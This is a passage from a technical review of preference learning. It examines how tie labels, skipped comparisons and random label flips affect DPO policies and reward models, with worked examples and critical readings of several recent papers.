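Both tie losses and the 50/50 loss are lowest at $\Delta_\pi = 0$, but they push the gap towards zero with different strengths. Chen and colleagues set $\theta = 3$ in Rao and Kupper's model and $\nu = 1$ in Davidson's, assuming that equally good responses tie half of the time. If the policy favours A with $\Delta_\pi = 3$ and the annotator declared a tie, the slope of the loss is 0.85 under Rao and Kupper's model, 0.45 with a 50/50 target and 0.32 under Davidson's model.

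Since every implicit gap is zero at the start of training, ties begin to act only after pairs with a winner have moved the policy. This follows from the optimal policy too. If annotators prefer A with probability $p$, the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a 60–40 preference multiplies the reference model's ratio of the two responses' probabilities by 58. An even split leaves the ratio unchanged, so a tie trains the policy to match the reference model's ratio on that pair.

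### Results on translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues tested the losses on ties that software had identified. They sampled 32 English translations of each Chinese or French sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. Ordinary DPO still treated the slightly higher-scoring translation in a tied pair as the winner. Ties made up half of the combined data.

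The summarization experiments used human comparisons that had no tie labels. To identify ties, a model was trained with DPO on all the comparisons, and the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap for each prompt was treated as a tie. About 14,000 pairs, or 15%, became ties. Another model compared the final policies' summaries with human-written ones.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO produced policies that scored lower, at nearly every distance from the reference model, than policies trained on clear pairs alone. The best policy on each task was trained only on clear pairs. Adding ties also kept the policies closer to the reference model, most noticeably in translation, where there were more ties.

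The enlarged dataset did not cause this harm when the new losses were used. Policies trained with either loss performed about as well as those trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs, while staying closer to the reference model. At the same distance from the reference model, they performed better. The two tie models performed about equally well, so the experiments give no reason to prefer one over the other.

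The researchers also tested how well each policy's implicit gaps separate ties from clear pairs on new Chinese–English translations. The table gives the results for $\beta = 0.1$ when Rao and Kupper's formulas are used to identify ties.

| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Standard deviation of the implicit gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
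| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

A gap of 13 corresponds to a preference of several hundred thousand to one. The policy trained without ties strongly favoured one of two translations that BLEURT scored almost equally. This may be the best argument for keeping ties, even where they don't improve the translations.

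The main comparison is between ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs and the new losses trained on clear and tied pairs. The new losses also treat clear pairs differently from DPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the ties. The experiments also used BLEURT both to choose the translation pairs and to grade the resulting policies, which could inflate the scores of any method that learns BLEURT's rankings well. In the version published at NeurIPS, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also report improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

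Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human tie labels either, which they name as their main limitation. They asked two language models whether the two responses in each of Anthropic's comparisons were equally good. Llama 3 found 847 ties among more than 160,000 pairs and Qwen2 found 3,553, so language models, like people, differ in how readily they declare ties. The researchers then varied the share of ties in a smaller training set and compared a policy trained with Rao and Kupper's loss against one trained with ordinary DPO on the original forced labels. The first policy won more often as the share of ties rose, and its lead was clearest when the data contained only ties.

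If training starts from the reference model, as it usually does, the new loss leaves the policy unchanged on a dataset of pure ties. The comparison then shows that ordinary DPO on forced labels for near-equal pairs made the model worse than no training, according to the language model used to judge the answers. This is useful evidence against training on those labels with the plain loss, but it doesn't show that a policy can learn anything from ties.

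Liu, Ge and Zhu also proposed removing the bias from existing forced-choice data by adjusting the gap inside the loss. On a model with 160 million parameters, the adjustment raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 53.3% to 60.4%. With the adjustment, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat ordinary DPO in 54% to 56% of decided comparisons. However, the algorithm as printed appears to adjust in the wrong direction. It puts the enlarged gap into the loss, so the reward model can match the labels with a smaller gap than before. In the worked example, the gap would end at 0.80, further from the true gap of 1 than the uncorrected 0.90. The improvement therefore probably did not come from removing the bias.

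### Labelers who may stay silent

*When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) makes the strongest claim for ties. It lets a labeler abstain when two responses differ by less than the labeler can reliably distinguish, and treats the abstention as a tie. Policies trained on labels from small language models that could abstain were better aligned than policies trained on forced choices from large language models or human experts. The paper concludes that allowing for a labeler's limits matters more than making the labeler more capable.

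In this result, the labelers that benefit from a tie option are small models, while the human experts they are compared with are forced to choose. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a tie option would improve human labels. The conclusion about capability also needs a further comparison, because a small labeler with a tie option differs from a large labeler without one in both size and the option to abstain. Testing small and large labelers, each with and without the option, would show which difference matters more. The paper also claims the advantage only when the training objective models ties properly.

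The framework also sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad". A tie loss constrains only the gap between two responses, so a policy can satisfy it while making both more likely or both less likely. Knowing that both are bad is a reason to make both less likely. The paper proposes several objectives that use this information to move the policy towards high-reward responses, while limiting unreliable updates that would shift it in arbitrary directions. The split is another reason to offer human annotators "both bad" as a separate answer from a tie. It makes labeling harder, though, since a model too weak to rank two responses may also be too weak to judge whether either is good.

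A developer can also look for undeclared ties in existing data. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a version of DPO that estimates, for each recorded preference, the probability that the pair is really a tie, and weakens the update accordingly. On UltraFeedback, a dataset that includes a quality score for each response, the researchers report that this estimate was higher for the fifth of pairs with the smallest score differences. They also replaced up to 30% of the pairs with pairs of equal score and concluded that the method detects these ties. They acknowledge that score differences are an imperfect guide to what people would call a tie.

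### Random labels on purpose

So far a coin toss has looked like a crude substitute for a proper tie model, but Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, recommend it as a remedy for a different problem. If the better answers in a dataset are usually also longer, DPO will learn to favour length, either because the winners are longer on average or because length and quality rise together and some of the weight for quality ends up on length. Moya and colleagues call length a spurious feature here because it predicts the label without making an answer better. They prove that even unlimited comparisons of the same kind don't remove the problem. The policy does well until it is used on prompts where length and quality are no longer correlated.

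Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and labels the winner at random. The loss function stays the same. Suppose the policy favours the longer response in such a pair by an implicit gap of 2. If the longer response is labelled the winner, the loss pushes the gap up with a slope of only 0.12, but if the shorter one is, the loss pushes the gap down with a slope of 0.88. On average the gap shrinks, and because the two responses are equally good, training can shrink it only by reducing the weight on length and other spurious features.

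For a simplified linear model, Moya and colleagues give a formula for the size of the effect. Let $t$ be the share of ties in the training data, and let $k$ be the variance of the spurious differences in the ties, relative to that in ordinary pairs. The spurious weights shrink to at most

$$\frac{1-t}{(1-t)+tk}$$

of their former size. With $k = 5$, this is 64% for one tie in ten pairs and 32% for three in ten.

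The earlier example, where coin tosses shrank a gap that should have been 1, differs because its annotators sometimes declared a tie between responses of unequal quality. Random labels on those pairs also reduced the reward for quality. Tie training assumes that tied responses are equally good. When they are only approximately equal, it loses a little of the quality signal while removing more of the spurious one.

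Experiments tested the method on a small neural network and on a language model with 1 billion parameters that chose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and number of employees were spurious features that correlated almost perfectly with quality in training.

| Training | Same correlations as in training | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
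|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in spurious features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties were added to the ordinary pairs, so the policies trained on ties also saw more data. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' post about the work, argues that extra ordinary data doesn't seem to help. With reversed correlations, the small network stayed at about 25% accuracy as its training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, but reached about 70% once ties made up a quarter of a large enough dataset. The post adds that the two kinds of tie had different effects in the hotel test, even though there were equal numbers of each. Both arguments are persuasive. The share of ties in the hotel data is less clear, since the paper's notation implies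 70% while the post gives 30%.

The post also considers the alternative of looking harder at nearly equal responses, deciding which is slightly better and training on that preference. The researchers argue that these decisions take more work and are the ones that spurious features are likely to corrupt. If annotators break near-ties in favour of the longer response, for example, training adds weight to length. Another alternative is to collect pairs in which the better response is shorter. These pairs reduce the weight on length faster than ties do, but this approach only works for features that someone has thought of. Too many such pairs would also teach the policy to dislike long answers, whereas ties stop changing the weight once it reaches zero.

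Moya and colleagues suggest that companies use the ties their annotators already declare, which some appear to collect and then discard. But a declared tie records the annotator's opinion, which may include the bias. Suppose she unknowingly adds half a point for length. She will then declare a tie between a long answer worth 1.0 and a short one worth 1.5, and training the two scores to be equal teaches the reward model that length is worth half a point. The theory excludes this case by assuming that spurious features don't affect people's preferences. Declared ties can therefore remove accidental correlations in the data, but not the annotators' own biases. When a commenter raised a similar objection, the researchers agreed that tie training can't improve on the best judgement available, though ties from careful annotators could still correct labels from hasty ones.

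Ties also differ in how much they help. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) calculates the effect of each tie on a policy already trained on ordinary pairs. A tie has no effect if the policy's implicit gap on it is already zero. Some ties can increase the policy's reliance on spurious features, because a tie whose responses differ in several of them may reduce the weight on one and raise it on another. Calculating the exact effect takes a lot of compute, so the paper also proposes a shortcut of keeping the ties with the largest implicit gaps. Selecting ties by either method reduced spurious reliance about as much as a larger random sample did.

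They built their ties by changing the style of a preferred response while keeping its content roughly the same, so a large gap was most likely due to a spurious feature. When annotators declare the ties, a large gap could equally mean that the annotator missed a serious mistake in one response. A developer who uses the shortcut on such data should have a second person check the selected pairs before training, because the rule that selects the most useful ties also selects the most harmful mislabeled ones.

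## What skipped pairs do to the training set

Developers usually discard skipped pairs because a skip, unlike a tie, provides no training target for the reward gap. How much harm this does depends on why the annotator skipped.

Training on the remaining pairs estimates the preferences of the people who answered:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, A, B, \text{answered})$$

When annotators can skip pairs, the labels estimate the probability that an annotator prefers A, given that the annotator didn't skip. The developer wants the probability for all annotators, including those who skipped. The two are equal if, on any given pair, annotators who would have chosen A skip as often as those who would have chosen B. Some kinds of pair may still become rarer in the training set, but the remaining labels are unbiased. If annotators who would have chosen B skip more often, the labels overstate the preference for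 A, and collecting more labels in the same way doesn't correct this.

### Four reasons for skipping

An annotator who sees almost no difference between two responses may skip the pair, while another would declare a tie. Discarding the skipped pair has the same effect as dropping a tie. It removes evidence that the gap in quality between the responses is small, and it overstates that gap if the annotator can't perceive differences below some threshold. A developer who records this reason for skipping separately can put the pair back as a tie.

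When both responses are bad, the decision to skip depends on their overall quality, which may be unrelated to which one is less bad. If it is unrelated, skipping doesn't bias the remaining labels, but the reward model is trained on few comparisons between two bad responses. Skipping also removes more pairs from hard prompts than from easy ones. Suppose half of 1,000 pairs come from hard prompts, where the language model writes an acceptable response 30% of the time, and half from easy prompts, where it does so 90% of the time. Both responses are unacceptable in 49% of the hard pairs and 1% of the easy ones. If annotators skip all of these, hard prompts drop from 50% of the training set to 34%.

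Annotators may skip a pair because they don't know enough about its subject to judge it. If they would otherwise have guessed at random, discarding the pair removes noise and leaves the other labels unbiased, but the training set then has fewer pairs on that subject. The pairs that remain are likely to be the easier ones, or ones labeled by people who overestimate what they know.

If annotators skip pairs at random to save effort, for instance because they are tired, the training set only gets smaller. But people who dislike reading may both skip long responses and prefer short ones. Suppose half of the annotators are patient and choose the longer response 70% of the time, while the other half are impatient and choose it 40% of the time. If everyone answered, the longer response would win 55% of comparisons, a reward gap of 0.20. If the impatient half skip every second pair, the longer response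 wins 60% of the remaining comparisons and the gap doubles to 0.41. The policy would then learn to write longer responses than the annotators as a group want. The rules for paying annotators for skipped pairs affect how often they skip to save effort.

### A subject that shrinks

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs are medical, and annotators skip 60% of those and 5% of the rest.

| | Pairs shown | Skipped | Remaining | Share before | Share after |
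|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 200 | 120 | 80 | 20% | 9.5% |
| Other | 800 | 40 | 760 | 80% | 90.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 840 | 100% | 100% |

Skipping has halved the medical share of the training set, even though the overall skip rate is only 16%. Having 80 medical labels instead of 200 increases the standard error of any estimate about medical answers by about 60%.

Skips can also bias the reward model if it applies what it learned on other subjects to medicine. Suppose each pair sets a firm answer against a cautious one, and annotators choose the firm answer in 60% of everyday pairs but only 20% of medical ones. A reward model that can't distinguish the subjects fits a single reward gap between firm and cautious answers to the pooled labels. Without skips, firm answers win 52% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.08. With skips, they win 56% of the time, and the gap triples to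 0.25. The real effect should be smaller, because a large reward model can recognise a medical prompt, but it has only 80 medical pairs from which to learn that annotators prefer caution there.

### Detecting and repairing the loss

The developer can see this only by keeping the skipped pairs. Sorting all 1,000 prompts by topic would then make the difference between skip rates of 60% and 5% obvious. Small topics are harder to judge. In a topic with 20 pairs and an ordinary skip rate of 5%, four or more skips occur by chance less than 2% of the time, but a developer who checks 50 such topics for that many skips should expect about one false alarm. Training a small model to predict skips from the prompt and the two responses also helps, because it can find patterns that span several topics, such as skips on long tables.

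Neither check shows whether the people who skipped would have answered differently from the rest. To find out, the developer needs answers on some of the skipped pairs, and can get them by asking the annotator for a guess or by showing a random sample of the skipped pairs to other people.

Reweighting the remaining pairs can restore the medical share to 20%. Each pair gets a weight of one divided by the response rate for its topic, which is 2.5 for medical pairs and 1.05 for the others. But for estimating an overall average, the 840 weighted labels are only as good as about 745 unweighted ones, and a wrong medical label counts two and a half times. Reweighting also assumes that the answered medical pairs resemble the skipped ones. If annotators answered the questions about colds and skipped those about drug interactions, reweighting gives more weight to the questions about colds without replacing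 the missing ones about drug interactions.

Sending the 120 skipped medical pairs to experts supplies the missing information, though perhaps not for every pair. *UltraMedical* (2024), a biomedical dataset, used three experts with at least three years of research experience to check a test for reward models. It kept only the samples on which at least two experts gave the same label, about 780 of 1,000. If there were only two possible answers, at least two of the three experts would always agree, so they either had a further answer or left some pairs blank. At that rate, the developer would get back about 94 of the 120 pairs, and the medical share would recover to 18.6%. The other 26 pairs, probably including the most contentious, would be discarded again.

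The experts should also see a sample of the 80 medical pairs that ordinary annotators did answer. If the two groups often disagree about which response is correct, those labels need replacing, and giving them a weight of 2.5 would only increase the influence of the errors on training. Rerouting should therefore come first, and reweighting can then make up for any remaining shortfall.

### Locating a boundary from skips

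Skips lose data, but they can also carry information if the developer knows why they happen. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) prove this in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* for active learning, in which the learner chooses which questions to ask.

In the simplest version, items lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label is 0 below an unknown boundary and 1 above it. The labeler either gives a label, which may be wrong, or abstains. The learner keeps an interval that should contain the boundary and repeatedly asks about the points one-quarter, one-half and three-quarters of the way along it. If the labeler gives a label significantly more often at the quarter point than at the midpoint, the boundary must be closer to the midpoint, and the learner cuts off the lowest quarter of the interval. The same comparison with the three-quarter point can remove the highest quarter. The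 learner also makes a cut whenever the labels show clearly which side of a point the boundary is on. Every cut leaves three-quarters of the interval, so 14 cuts find the boundary to within 0.01.

How many questions this takes depends on the labeler. Write $d$ for an item's distance from the boundary, $\epsilon$ for the error the learner will accept, and $f$ for a function that never decreases as $d$ grows. Yan and colleagues set three conditions:

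- Under Condition 1, the abstention rate never falls as $d$ shrinks, and the labels given at any point are wrong at most half of the time. This is enough to make the learner's final answer correct to within $\epsilon$ with high probability, if it reaches one.
- Condition 2 adds limits. The abstention rate is at most $1-f(d)$, and the error rate among answers is at most $\tfrac12(1-Cd^{\beta})$, where $C$ and $\beta$ are constants. The number of questions then grows at most as $\epsilon^{-2\beta}/f(\epsilon/2)$, apart from logarithmic factors.
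- Condition 3 makes the abstention rate exactly $1-f(d)$ and requires $f$ to drop by at least a fixed fraction whenever the distance shrinks by a third. Together with Condition 1, it reduces the number of questions to about $1/f(\epsilon/2)$.

With $f(d)=d$ and $\beta=1$, halving the acceptable error takes eight times as many questions under Condition 2 and twice as many under Condition 3. The last formula no longer contains the constant $\beta$, which describes how quickly labels become unreliable near the boundary. A learner could ignore the labels, use only the abstentions, and still be close to optimal.

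The equivalent for comparisons is a fixed response B paired with a series of versions of A, each with a little more useful detail than the last. Annotators prefer B to the barest version of A, and the fullest version of A to B. The boundary is the version exactly as good as B, where the reward gap is zero. Condition 1 then requires annotators to skip more often as the gap shrinks, and to the same extent on both sides of the boundary.

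Of the four reasons for skipping, only closeness fits that description. Annotators who skip 60% of medical pairs whatever the gap resemble Yan and colleagues' example of a useless signal, a labeler who abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Annotators who skip to avoid reading would do so most often at the fullest version of A, and a learner that trusted the skips could place the boundary there. Under Yan and colleagues' conditions, an abstention never misleads the learner, as a noisy label might, but this isn't true of skips in general.

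Condition 3 is also very demanding. If $f$ loses a fixed fraction every time the distance shrinks by a third, it reaches zero at the boundary, so the labeler must abstain on almost every item there. People don't abstain that often; in the dot experiment, participants pressed "not sure" on only 14% of the pairs that differed by two dots. If the skip rate peaks at about that level and declines steadily on either side, the learner must detect a small difference between two moderate rates, and halving the error takes about four times as many questions. Labels whose error rate follows Condition 2 with $\beta=1$ do equally well.

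Two further differences limit the theory's use for reward models. Yan and colleagues' learner can query the same point repeatedly and get a fresh response each time, whereas an annotator remembers the pair. And for a boundary in many dimensions, the learner repeats the search at every point of a grid. With ten features and the least smooth boundaries the theory covers, halving the error multiplies the number of grid points by 512. Even a perfectly located boundary would show only which responses are equally good, and the policy's training also depends on how much better some responses are than others.

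### Skips that use up a budget

An annotation project is closer to the setting of Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*. Here the learner has a fixed pool of items and a fixed number of questions. An abstention uses up one question, and asking again would bring the same response. The two algorithms they propose learn one model of the labels and another of the abstentions, and use both to choose the next item. One of them picks the item with the highest value of

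$$1 - r^2 - (1-r)^2\sum_y p_y^2$$

where $r$ is the predicted chance of an abstention and $p_y$ the predicted probability of label $y$. For an item whose label is a coin toss, the value is 0.5 if an answer is certain, 0.67 if the chance of an abstention is one-third, and 0 if an abstention is certain. The peak isn't at $r=0$ because the formula also rewards the learner for finding out when the labeler abstains.

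Nguyen and colleagues tested the algorithms on sorting newsgroup posts into two topics, with simulated abstentions and 300 questions per run. When the labeler abstained on posts from unrelated groups, the algorithms consistently beat both random selection and ordinary active learning once the abstention rate exceeded 40%. When the labeler abstained on easy posts, they did well at abstention rates above 50%. Abstention on hard posts was the most difficult case, and the algorithms beat the alternatives only at rates between 20% and 40%. At other rates, neither they nor ordinary active learning did much better than random selection.

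Abstention near the boundary is therefore the best case in one paper and the worst in the other. This is partly because Nguyen and colleagues' algorithms treat labels and abstentions as unrelated. When the labeler abstains, the learner updates only its model of abstentions, so it can't use the abstention as evidence that the boundary is near. It also uses up questions on hard posts, where an answer would be most informative, without getting a label.

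The advantage returned when the researchers gave the algorithms a good estimate of the abstention rate from the start. They got this estimate by fitting a model to the labeler's abstentions on the whole training set, which no developer has at the beginning of a project. But developers could instead estimate the rate from records of what the same annotators skipped in earlier batches, which is another reason to keep the skipped pairs.

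### Simulated robots

Researchers who train simulated robots from comparisons have tried several ways of handling unanswerable questions. The method in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) is designed to avoid them by weighing how much a correct answer would reveal against the person's ability to give one confidently. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) uses 100 simulated people to compare training on "About Equal" answers with ignoring those answers and removing the questions. Ignoring the answers led to worse learning in three of four tasks and made very little difference in the fourth.

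The B-Pref benchmark seems to show the opposite, since simulated teachers who skipped pairs or declared ties beat the perfect labeler on its four-legged walking task. Lee and colleagues describe the skipped pairs as showing similar behaviours, but the published algorithm skips a pair when both clips are poor, meaning that neither earns 10% of what the current policy earns on average over the same stretch of time. The benefit of skipping is therefore evidence about pairs in which both clips are bad, while the result for declared ties is evidence about close pairs.

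It's unclear why skipping poor pairs helped. Perhaps comparing two ways of falling over provides little information about how to walk. As a robot improves, it also produces better clips for later questions, so the poor ones drop out of the comparisons anyway. When a language-model developer collects one fixed set of pairs, better answers don't replace the poor ones in this way, and a reward model that is never trained on comparisons between two bad answers may still have to score many bad answers.

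Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, studied skips on close pairs. Their simulated labeler skips when the total rewards of two clips differ by less than a threshold. The threshold depends on a "skip rate" of 0.5 or 0.7, which is a fraction of the average reward, not the share of pairs skipped. To avoid such pairs, they train an encoder that represents each clip as a point. Training pulls the two clips of a skipped pair together and pushes the clips of an answered pair apart. It also places preferred clips near one another and rejected clips near one another. New questions then come mostly from pairs at distances where the labeler has tended to answer, so the skips help to choose the next questions even though the reward model never trains on a skipped pair.

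The table compares CLARIFY with OPRL, a method that collects labels for the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. The threshold is 0.5.

| Task | Answerable questions, CLARIFY | Answerable questions, OPRL | Result, CLARIFY | Result, OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 32% | 77.5% success | 57.3% success |
| Hammering a nail | 63% | 13% | 26.8% success | 14.8% success |
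| Sweeping an object into place | 69% | 26% | 68.0% success | 61.0% success |
| Walking on two legs | 47% | 16% | return of 796 | return of 646 |

Choosing pairs by disagreement alone led to many skips, including seven of every eight questions on the hammering task. A simpler baseline got answers to half of its questions on that task but succeeded only 0.1% of the time, so getting more answers doesn't guarantee better results. When Mu and colleagues asked only the questions most likely to get an answer, success fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on the dial task and from 68.0% to 48.6% on sweeping. They say this was probably because the questions became too similar. A developer who assigns annotators only the pairs they are sure to answer could run into the same problem.

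Adding the part of the training that uses skips raised success by about six points on both of those tasks, compared with only grouping the preferred and rejected clips. But the labeler skipped pairs only because the clips were close, so those pairs could also have gone into the reward model as ties. LiRE, one of the competing methods, normally uses ties this way, but the researchers excluded the close pairs from its training too. The experiments therefore don't show whether avoiding close pairs is better than asking about them and recording ties.

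Mu and colleagues also ran a small test with people on the two-legged walking task, with three runs of 100 labels for each method. The labelers answered 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of OPRL's, a much smaller difference than in the simulation. Their answers matched the true reward 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with OPRL, and the trained walkers earned average returns of 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL. The labelers were the researchers, who knew the tasks well. In a separate check, they skipped less and made fewer mistakes as the difference in reward between two clips grew. This agrees with Condition 1, at least for skips by experts looking at short clips with no reason to save effort.

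## How label errors change the reward model

Even the researchers who labelled pairs of simulated walkers for CLARIFY contradicted the true reward on 13% of the pairs they answered. The effect of wrong labels on a reward model depends on how they are distributed across pairs and annotators. The effect is easiest to calculate when every label has the same chance of being flipped.

### Equal flips on every pair

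Let $p$ be the chance that an annotator prefers A to B, and $e$ the flip rate. A label in favour of A then appears either when she prefers A and the label doesn't flip, or when she prefers B and it does:

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

The reward model learns from $q$, the share of labels that favour A, so the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped. With a true gap of 1, people prefer A 73.1% of the time, but only 63.9% of the labels favour A, and the fitted gap is 0.57. A true gap of 3 is fitted as 1.22. Even if everybody prefers A, a fifth of the labels favour B, so the fitted gap can't exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39.

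| Flip rate | Fitted gap when the true gap is 1 | Fitted gap when the true gap is 3 | Largest possible fitted gap | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3.00 | No limit | 1 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 2.28 | 2.94 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.83 | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 25 |

Christiano and colleagues assume that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right, so their assumption corresponds to the 5% row.

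Large gaps lose a bigger share of their size than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, a gap of 1 keeps 57% of its size and a gap of 3 keeps 41%, so serious mistakes and minor flaws get more similar scores. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't undo this.

The order of two responses survives, because

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, the preferred response still gets most of them. With three or more responses, the effect is harder to work out because flipped labels no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. At a flip rate of 20%, fitting each score gap separately gives 0.57 for a gap of 1, 0.99 for a gap of 2 and 1.22 for a gap of 3. The first two fitted gaps add up to 1.56 rather than 1.22, so no single set of scores can match all three.

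*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited labels spread evenly over all pairs of responses, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. If every label has the same probability $e < 1/2$ of being flipped, an average of $b$ becomes $(1-2e)b+e$, which leaves the ranking unchanged. With enough data, the reward model therefore still ranks the responses correctly.

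Label errors increase the number of labels needed to detect which response is preferred. At a flip rate of 20%, the winner's lead over an even split is only 0.6 times as large, while the chance variation in a close vote is about the same. The uncertainty of a vote share falls with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting the smaller lead takes $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8, times as many labels. For a flip rate of $e$, the factor is $1/(1-2e)^2$. This formula is exact only for very close pairs. At a 20% flip rate, a pair with a true gap of 1 needs about 3.3 times as many labels.

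### Experiments with random flips

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (HH-RLHF), UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data and report that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were flipped.

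Their figures are less reassuring. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88%. These percentages make the loss look small because random guessing is already right half of the time. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing would achieve 71% of that peak. A model that keeps 78.9% of it scores 55% and has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

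That lowest figure is for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF. The chat version of the same model kept 92.7%. Its developers had already fine-tuned it partly on HH-RLHF, so it may have learned from the unflipped labels before the experiment.

As more labels were flipped, the models' preference probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula predicts. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, because the original model was overconfident and the flips lowered its confidence. A developer who looks only at calibration could therefore mistake worse labels for better ones.

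If random flips act mainly like a loss of data, the experiment's results on dataset size should predict the drop in accuracy. Flipping 30% of the labels is like dividing the dataset by 6.25, or halving it about 2.6 times. On SafeRLHF, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4–4.7% on average, which suggests a drop of 6–12%. The actual drops were 6–15% of peak accuracy. The agreement is rough, but it helps explain why large datasets tolerate random flips so well, since much of their data was adding little anyway.

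The probabilities collapsed towards 50% sooner on HH-RLHF and the Arena votes than on the other datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have contained more noise to begin with. Added flips do compound existing ones, so if 20% of a dataset's labels are already flipped, flipping a random 30% of all its labels raises the total to 38%. But the researchers also found that paired responses tend to be much more alike in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. If the true gaps between responses are smaller, the probabilities will reach 50% sooner even without any errors in the original labels.

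Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, measured regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response that the reward model scores highest. Each prompt was a list of ten numbers with two possible responses, whose true rewards were known. They trained the reward model on 16,384 comparisons and, in 10% to 80% of them, replaced the true preference probability with a random one between 40% and 60%. As that share grew, regret rose and varied more from run to run.

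The replacement probabilities average 50%, so each replaced label is in effect a coin toss. Replacing 80% of the pairs this way is therefore the same as a uniform flip rate of 40%, at which the 16,384 labels are worth about as much as 655 clean ones. So the result doesn't conflict with the claim that the order survives, which holds only when data is plentiful.

Luo and colleagues describe the replaced labels as ambiguous and see the result as a reason to consider filtering ambiguous pairs out of real datasets. But in their experiment, the labels become ambiguous while the responses still differ in quality as much as before. When people split over two real responses, the two may be almost equally good. Choosing the worse one then does little harm, and dropping the pair removes evidence that they are close in quality.

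They also prove how much clear preferences help. Let $\varepsilon$ be the squared error of the learned rewards and let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, be larger when the best response seldom wins only narrowly. Apart from a constant, regret is then at most

$$\varepsilon^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

For a squared error of 0.001, this is 0.1 at $\alpha=0$, 0.03 at $\alpha=0.5$ and close to 0.001 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. A scoring error changes the choice only if it is larger than the gap between the responses' scores, which happens less often when the gaps are wide.

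### When some pairs are harder to judge

People make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators err more often when the true scores are close, and model the chance of a correct label as $\sigma(k\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the true gap and $k$ is the annotator's ability. An annotator with $k=0$ is right half the time, and one with a very large $k$ is almost always right. If errors follow this curve exactly, they do less damage than uniform flips. With $k=0.5$, for example, every fitted gap is half the true one, but fitted gaps have no upper limit, and doubling the fitted scores restores the true gaps.

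The error rate then depends on the responses as well as the annotator. Sun and colleagues calculate it for pairs whose scores come from the same normal distribution. An annotator with $k=1$ labels 67.5% of the pairs correctly if the variance of the scores is 1, and 84.3% if it is 10. If the policy starts to write answers of more similar quality, the same annotators will therefore make more errors, and a flip rate measured on an earlier batch will be too low.

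The result for uniform flips does not hold for other patterns of error. Suppose that 80% of the pairs are clear, with a flip rate of 2.5%, and 20% are close, with a flip rate of 40%. If every pair had the average flip rate of 10%, the developer would need 1.6 times as many labels, but on the close pairs she needs 25 times as many.

The order can also change when one response is harder to judge than the others. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and A is a technical answer that few annotators can follow. Labels flip 40% of the time in comparisons involving A and never in comparisons between B and C.

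| | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 73% | 55% |
| A beats C | 88% | 58% |
| B beats C | 73% | 73% |
| A's average | 81% | 56% |
| B's average | 50% | 59% |
| C's average | 19% | 35% |

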